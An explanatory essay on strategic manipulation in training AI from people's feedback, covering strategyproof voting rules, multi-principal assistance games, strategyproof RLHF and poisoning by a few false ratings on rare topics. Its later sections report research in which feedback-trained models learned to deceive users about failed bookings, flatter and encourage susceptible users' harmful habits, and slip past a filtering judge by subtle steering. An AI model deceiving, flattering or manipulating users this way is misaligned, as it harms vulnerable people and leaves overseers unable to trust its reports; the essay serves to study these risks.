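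Volume usually fits this definition, but suppose Chloe wants the music either loud enough to drown out the street or off altogether. She likes 0.8 best, then silence, and she prefers 0.2 to 0.5. If she sets her dial to 0 instead of 0.8, the median falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so she gets a result she prefers by lying.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, for single-peaked preferences, the ordinary median is one of a family of strategyproof rules. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) describes how they work. With n voters, the designer adds n − 1 phantom voters, whose positions don't depend on the real votes. The rule then picks the median of all 2n − 1 positions.

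The three housemates need two phantoms. With one phantom at 0 and the other at 1, the result is the ordinary median. With both at 0, the result is always the quietest request, which might suit a house with a baby. With phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3, the rule gives minorities some weight. If Ana and Ben want silence and Chloe wants full volume, the ordinary median is 0, but this rule gives 1/3, the share of people who want full volume. Jennings and colleagues prove that the rule with evenly spaced phantoms is the only strategyproof rule with this kind of proportionality.

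Manipulation is much harder to prevent when the options, like music genres, don't lie on a line. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published the central theorem in 1973 and 1975 respectively. It covers voting rules that always name a single winner, allow at least three options to win, and let voters rank the options in any order. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

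The result depends on all of these conditions. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the one you like less never helps you. With single-peaked preferences, choosing the median of the voters' favourites is strategyproof. A rule that involves chance can be too. If the housemates drew a name from a hat and played that person's favourite, nobody would have a reason to lie. But chance doesn't help much, because Gibbard later proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules that only one voter can influence and rules that always pick from the same two options.

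A standard reward model, which can rank options by Borda count, has no such protection. In the gym, B beat A by 1.4 to 1.2, although 60 percent of members preferred A. If slightly more than a third of that majority claim to like B least, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins. Their only lie is to rank B below a playlist they actually dislike more.

### Does lying pay under Shelton's algorithm?

Shelton's algorithm works out from each trainer's rewards how that trainer should vote. He claimed that, for any kind of choice, this ensures no trainer could do better by lying about the rewards.

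The claim holds in the volume example. If the dials give the share of tracks that each person wants played loud, the player has one situation and two actions. The program exaggerates on everyone's behalf, voting 0 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 1 for Chloe, which averages to 0.5. Chloe gains nothing by claiming to want 0.9 or 1.0, because the program already casts the strongest possible vote for her.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, Renault and Trannoy (2005) found that when people vote strategically and the outcome is the average of their votes, only one outcome is possible, and a median formula gives it. For three people with equal weight, the formula amounts to Moulin's rule with phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3. So with one situation and two actions, Shelton's claim follows from Moulin's result.

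His general argument is weaker. A Nash equilibrium rules out gains only while the other votes stay fixed, but a trainer who lies about rewards changes the preferences that the program fits, and the program then recalculates everyone's votes.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that this difference can make lying profitable. In one example, two firms sell the same product, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce. Each firm tells its software what a unit costs to make, and the two programs then compete until they reach an equilibrium. The true cost is 1/2 for both firms.

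| Reported costs | Quantities | True profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest (1/2) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| First firm claims 3/8 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| Both claim 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

When the first firm claims a lower cost, its software produces more than is profitable at the old price. But the other firm's software responds by cutting back, which more than makes up for the loss. If both firms lie as well as they can, both end up worse off than if they had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that the result also holds if another program computes the equilibrium directly, as Shelton's algorithm does.

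They didn't study that algorithm, but the same kind of lie works in Shelton's cargo world. When all three receivers there are honest, the agent picks each of its four routes a quarter of the time, and each receiver gets a delivery on about 6.3 of every 100 trips.

Suppose one receiver rewards every visit, whether or not the agent brings anything. The program then treats loading as irrelevant to this receiver and puts the receiver's whole vote on visits. The other two still need cargo, so the program raises their votes for loading from 1/4 to 1/3. The agent now goes to the loading place on 2/9 of its trips and to the liar on 1/3. The liar gets a delivery on 2/9 × 1/3 of the trips, or about 7.4 in every 100, while the honest receivers drop to about 4.9 each. If all three receivers reward every visit, the agent never goes to load, and none of them gets a delivery.

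This calculation uses Shelton's formulas and assumes that the program fits the false preference exactly. It shows that the claim isn't true in general. Such lies may still be hard to find, because the receiver has to foresee how the program will change the others' votes.

### Making a lie cost something

Another approach is to make trainers lose something by lying. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that learns what several people want by watching what they do, then acts for all of them. A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), developed the idea further. Both papers apply Gibbard's theorems with demonstrations in place of votes.

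The robot in their experiments uses a common method. It looks for a policy whose behaviour matches the average of the demonstrations, for example in how much time it spends in each kind of place. A strategic person can work backwards from that average:

best false demonstration = N × (what I want) − (sum of the others' demonstrations)

N is the number of people. For the volume dials, Chloe's best lie would be 3 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 1.7, but her dial stops at 1.0, so she turns it all the way up. Finding the best lie is harder when a demonstration is a whole path through a grid, but Fickinger and colleagues give a fast method for computing it. Designers therefore can't rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

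One advantage of demonstrations over button presses is that people have to live with what they demonstrate. Suppose the three housemates each vote for piano, jazz or techno, and the music player breaks ties at random. Chloe values piano at 0.5, jazz at 0.4 and techno at 0.1. Ana votes for jazz and Ben for techno. If Chloe votes honestly for piano, the three-way tie is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for jazz instead, jazz wins and she gets 0.4.

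Suppose instead that people vote by listening to their choice on headphones for as long as the player will later play the winner. If she pretends to prefer jazz, she now loses 0.1 and gains only 0.07, so she is better off being honest. For three voters and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that voting this way reduces the share of possible preferences that can make lying worthwhile from 1/3 to 1/9.

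In a "collegial" arrangement, honesty is always the best strategy if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and people care more than M times as much about their own demonstration as about what the robot does afterwards. In a simulated grid with one honest and one strategic person, the strategic one became honest once this weight exceeded about 100.

Longer demonstrations have a similar effect. In the first paper, Fickinger and colleagues consider a robot that acts once, after the people have finished demonstrating, and follows a plurality vote on their most frequent choices. If every reward is below 1 and everyone's favourite beats their second choice by more than 0.1, more than 20 rounds of demonstration each are enough to make honesty the best strategy.

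These conditions are hard to meet, because people train agents to save themselves work. If a robot watches for an hour and then acts for a year, the hour matters little by comparison, and lying becomes worthwhile again. Trainers who give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up sacrifice almost nothing to begin with.

Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. The researchers think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where they have a reputation to lose. That is plausible, but people can also damage their reputations by sharing unpopular opinions. Someone who disagrees with their employer might stay silent, and Tay would then have learned only from opinions people were willing to share at work.

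### What strategyproof training gives up

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that trainers can manipulate two methods of training on comparisons from people who disagree. In a version of their example with two answers, one trainer cares only about detail and the other only about friendliness.

| | Detail | Friendliness |
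|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 |

A method that maximizes total reward will pick A, which is worth 1 in total, including 0.5 to the first trainer. But suppose the first trainer makes choices as if they disliked friendliness as much as they like detail. A then seems to be worth 0 to this trainer, and its apparent total falls to 0.5. The method now picks B, which is worth 0.75, all of it to the first trainer.

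The other method was MaxMin-RLHF, which improves the policy for whichever group has the lowest reward. Suppose the second trainer cares equally about detail and friendliness. If both trainers are honest, the method chooses A, which gives each of them 0.5. If the first trainer tells the same lie as before, they appear badly off under A, so the method switches to B. Trainers therefore have a reason to appear worse off than they are.

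The damage can be much greater than in this example. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case in which one trainer falsely claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The method then picks an answer that is nearly worthless to everyone, no matter how many other trainers are honest.

Strategyproof methods avoid this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k trainers, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total reward. Suppose the housemates use a strategyproof method in which they draw a name from a hat and get that person's favourite. Ana values jazz at 1, Ben values techno at 1 and Chloe values silence at 1, and none of them gets anything from the others' favourites. All three value piano at 0.9. The draw gives a total reward of 1, while piano would give 2.7. As the value each of them places on piano approaches 1, the ratio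 of the first total to the second approaches 1/3.

A vote between piano and one other genre would be strategyproof, and it would find the compromise if the other genre were the right one. But the designer would have to choose that genre before knowing anybody's taste, and with hundreds of possible compromises would almost certainly choose the wrong one. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that a strategyproof method usually loses this much.

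To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues go back to the median. They assume each trainer scores answers by adding up weighted features, such as detail and friendliness. Their algorithm estimates each trainer's weights from their comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. It allows for estimation error by judging each policy under the least favourable weights that fit the data.

Taking the median of the trainers' weights for each feature works if the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The sign of the median weight on friendliness then determines whether the answers are as friendly or as unfriendly as possible. Suppose three trainers give friendliness weights of 2, 0.5 and −5. The average is negative, so averaging would make the answers unfriendly. The median is 0.5, so the answers are friendly, and the third trainer can't change this by claiming −50.

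If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. Since it has to estimate them, a small incentive remains, but the limit on what a liar can gain halves when each trainer answers four times as many questions. The assumption about features is more of a problem, because more detail in real answers usually means more length. A trainer who dislikes long answers might therefore have a reason to misreport how much they value detail.

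The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss in total reward shrinks as trainers are added, but their proof assumes that the median weight settles close to the average weight. This assumption is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but it fails for the college chatbot's information about the Pell Grant, which has an average effect of +1.2 on the students and a median effect of −1. Adding more students in the same proportions changes neither number. The poorer students can't show how much they need the information, because the median rule prevents exaggeration by ignoring strength of feeling.

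Some other proposals pay trainers so that honest answers earn them the most. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. They didn't test their own algorithm on human or simulated trainers, so only their proofs support it.

### How much a few false ratings can do

Some people who send false ratings have no preference about the answers and only want to change the model. Researchers usually treat them as attackers rather than strategic trainers. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several defences against such attackers. Some are designed for an attacker who can alter a fixed share of the data, including the behaviour that people were rating, and others for one who only reverses choices.

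The share of a dataset that has been manipulated can be a misleading measure of the danger. Suppose a company collects 100,000 comparisons, and only 40 of them concern a particular medicine. Trainers preferred the cautious answer in 30 and the reckless one in 10. Adding 25 false comparisons would give the reckless answer a majority on that topic, although they make up only 0.025 percent of the data. The model's average accuracy would hardly change. This example is simplified, because real reward models also learn from related topics, which might weaken the effect.

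A median limits the damage attackers can do when everyone rates the same thing. If 100 honest people set a volume dial and 10 attackers set theirs to 1.0, the median moves from the middle of the honest settings to a point between the 55th and 56th lowest honest settings. The attackers can push it outside the honest range only if they are at least as numerous as the honest people. With an average, every attacker pulls the result towards 1.0, and if the dial had no upper limit, a single attacker could move the result anywhere.

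An attacker who concentrates on a rare topic may also get past filters like those of Ju and colleagues. Those filters worked against most trolls but backfired when the data contained no honest labels for the kind of message the trolls sent.

### When the agent exploits its trainers

Trainers can mislead the agent, but training can also produce an agent that misleads its trainers. This is because any behaviour that earns approval becomes more common, including deception that the trainers don't notice.

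Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from four kinds of conversation. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

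| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it at first | To leave out the risks |
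| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In these tests, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for the conversations about harmful habits, since many people would value honest advice. They divided the users into a susceptible group, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and a larger group who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

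An invented example shows why so small a group matters. Suppose 98 of 100 users give +1 for sound advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other two do the opposite. A model earns 98 − 2 = 96 if it gives everyone sound advice and −96 if it encourages everyone. It earns 100 if it gives the 98 sound advice and encourages the other two. The majority's ratings therefore protect the minority only as long as the model can't tell the two groups apart. The effect remained when the researchers removed the information about gullibility but left other differences between the users' descriptions, so the model didn't need to be told who was gullible.

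Strategyproof rules don't protect against this, because the susceptible users honestly approve of the answer they got. Making them live with the consequences doesn't help much either if the consequences come weeks after they approve the answer. In the booking conversations, the user couldn't see that the tool had failed, so even a careful and independent person would have rewarded the lie.

### Safeguards that partly failed

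One of two safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the data.

The other was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is harder to catch because a person might give the same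 advice sincerely.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also didn't reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues found that the models often scored about the same on them as before training. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the scores didn't differ at all from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour continued.

Benchmarks use the same prompts for every model, and these prompts don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Reading a random sample of real conversations would be better, but if 2 percent of users are susceptible, a sample of 100 conversations has a 13 percent chance of including none of theirs. Williams and colleagues suggest checking the model on the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which usually only the developer can do. In Williams and colleagues' tests, the automatic judge was good at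 spotting open encouragement but not subtle steering.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model nearly always presented the harmful answer as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. A developer who read only the reasoning might conclude that the model meant well. But as the researchers point out, such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it isn't good evidence of an intention to manipulate either.

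The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The study shows that a model will learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist and give recognizable signs, but not how many real users are like this. The researchers themselves call their setup for advice on new habits unrealistic. They also trained mostly on conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable, and the harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

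Some evidence from real people comes from a user study by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues describe. Models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. The stakes were lower, and those people were outside evaluators. A model usually knows nothing about such evaluators, so it can learn what fools them in general but can't adapt to a particular one.

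In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and a chatbot in Meta's experiment with hearts constantly said goodbye. Both cases showed that live chatbots can also pick up habits that users reward but developers don't want. However, the chatbots changed how they treated people in general, and neither case is evidence that a live chatbot singled out susceptible users.

Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if each user has a separately trained model. A shared model has to detect from context which users are susceptible, and it loses approval when it wrongly treats a user as susceptible. A model trained only on Chloe's ratings can't lose anyone else's approval this way.
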